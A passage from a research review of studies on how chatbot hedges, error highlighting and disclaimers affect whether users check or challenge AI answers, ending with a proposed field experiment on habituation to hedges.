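*U-Lens* describes a prototype that marks doubtful phrases and doubtful connections between them, ranks them, and explains what might be wrong with each. Eighteen people used it on one long answer and used a simpler display on another, which labelled each sentence's support as low, medium or high. They could check only five points in each answer before passing it to an imaginary teammate.

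| Average result | Sentence labels | Full prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes |
| Checks spent on points with no error (of 5) | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Correct judgements about the points checked | 62.5% | 72.5% |

The savings in time and wasted checks were significant, but the gain in correct judgements was not. With the prototype, about 97% of checks were of real errors, so anyone who called every checked point wrong would have been right nearly every time, yet people were right only 72.5% of the time. In roughly a quarter of checks, they apparently looked at an error and failed to identify it, even with Wikipedia available.

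The marks also drew attention away from the rest of the text. One participant said there was "no way" they would verify a sentence the system hadn't marked. Nobody read an answer without cues, so the study can't show whether this extra trust in unmarked text outweighs the benefit of the marks. The participants were aged 18 to 26 and knew their task was to find errors, which ordinary readers usually aren't trying to do.

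### When people question answers in real conversations

Records of real conversations avoid most of these artificial conditions. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied 489,283 chatbot answers, each paired with the user's next message, from conversations that people had shared publicly or agreed to have recorded. In about three-quarters of these pairs, the user was responding to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. A language model labelled each of those responses as accepting the answer, checking it ("Are you sure?") or challenging it (disputing it or offering a correction).

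People checked or challenged 28.7% of these answers. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five such replies, they questioned more than 70% of the answers. These conversations were more common in technical help (14.0%) and information seeking (12.4%) than in writing (5.2%). People were also more likely to question an answer if they had questioned the one before, but mostly because they were more sceptical throughout some conversations than others.

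Hedges made little difference to whether people checked or accepted answers. In the table below, a value of 1.10 means that the ratio of checking to accepting was 10% higher for answers with that feature, after adjusting for topic, model and length.

| Feature of the answer | Checking | Challenging |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge or other sign of uncertainty | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| Suggestion to verify the answer | 1.23 | 1.24 |
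| Disclaimer | 1.47 | 1.67 |
| Web address | 1.73 | 1.86 |
| Refusal | 1.83 | 2.09 |

(The figures for web addresses come from a model with less detailed controls.)

If people question 28.7% of unhedged answers, these ratios imply that they question between 29.5% and 30.7% of hedged ones. The link was clearest in technical help, where people were slightly more likely to check a hedged answer and less likely to challenge it. Perhaps when a chatbot expresses doubt about a computer fault, people ask a follow-up question instead of arguing.

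This is a much weaker response than in the medical experiment, where people reported doing their own search for 8 to 11 percentage points more of the hedged answers than the unhedged ones. But the studies measured different things. Biswas and Lin could see only what people typed to the chatbot. They would have counted someone who read a hedge, searched the web and came back satisfied as accepting the answer, and would have missed anyone who left the conversation.

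Their software also identified hedges using word lists that included phrases as mild as "may be". A person who reviewed about 20 of the flagged answers found that only 72% expressed uncertainty. Both problems would hide part of any real effect of "I'm not sure". But chatbots may hedge more on difficult questions, which people might have queried anyway, so the hedges may not explain all of the small association. Biswas and Lin also didn't know which answers were correct, so they can't tell from their records whether hedges helped anyone avoid an error.

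### Whether people stop noticing hedges

People often stop noticing a warning they see every day. This habituation could eliminate the benefit of hedging within weeks, but no published study seems to have tested whether it happens with hedges in chatbot answers. *The Transparency Trap* (2026), a paper on AI disclaimers, warns that repeated disclaimers can become "routine background text", but bases this claim on earlier research into warnings.

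There are indirect hints both that people come to ignore hedges they see often and that they don't. Japanese speakers discount hedges, which are common in Japanese. Habituation would predict this, but it may only reflect what the phrases mean. In the games with Marvin, people relied less on hedged answers as the rounds went on. But they received feedback after every answer and could see that the hedges were informative.

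*Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) is the closest field study. For two weeks, 45 frequent chatbot users ran a browser extension in which a second language model reviewed each reply and flagged problems such as overconfidence and possibly made-up content. The flags appeared below the reply and covered 14 kinds of problem, so they were quite different from a hedge. Nearly all participants reported becoming more aware of the risks, but this didn't necessarily lead to any visible change in behaviour.

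Researchers could test habituation with a similar extension that adds hedges to a chatbot's answers for three months. They would randomly assign regular users to see hedges on either 5% or 50% of factual answers, and the extension would hedge the answers rated least certain by the best available measure. If it hedged answers at random, researchers couldn't tell whether users ignored the hedges because of habituation or because they had correctly learned that the hedges were uninformative.

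In the first and last weeks, everyone would also take a short quiz with the chatbot's help. The chatbot's answers would include planted errors, some of them hedged, and the researchers would correct the errors right after the quiz so that nobody went on believing them. Suppose a hedge lowers acceptance of errors by 15 percentage points in the first week and by half as much in the last. If each quiz has eight errors, four of them hedged, the researchers would need about 350 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the decline in the hedge's effect. Starting some people a month later than others would help separate the effect of long exposure from that of updates to the chatbot.

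For the final quiz, the extension would switch half of each group to a new phrase, such as "I couldn't confirm this, but". If people reacted more to the new phrase than to the old one, they had probably stopped noticing the old one, and varying the wording might help. If they ignored both, they had more likely decided that the chatbot's warnings weren't worth acting on.
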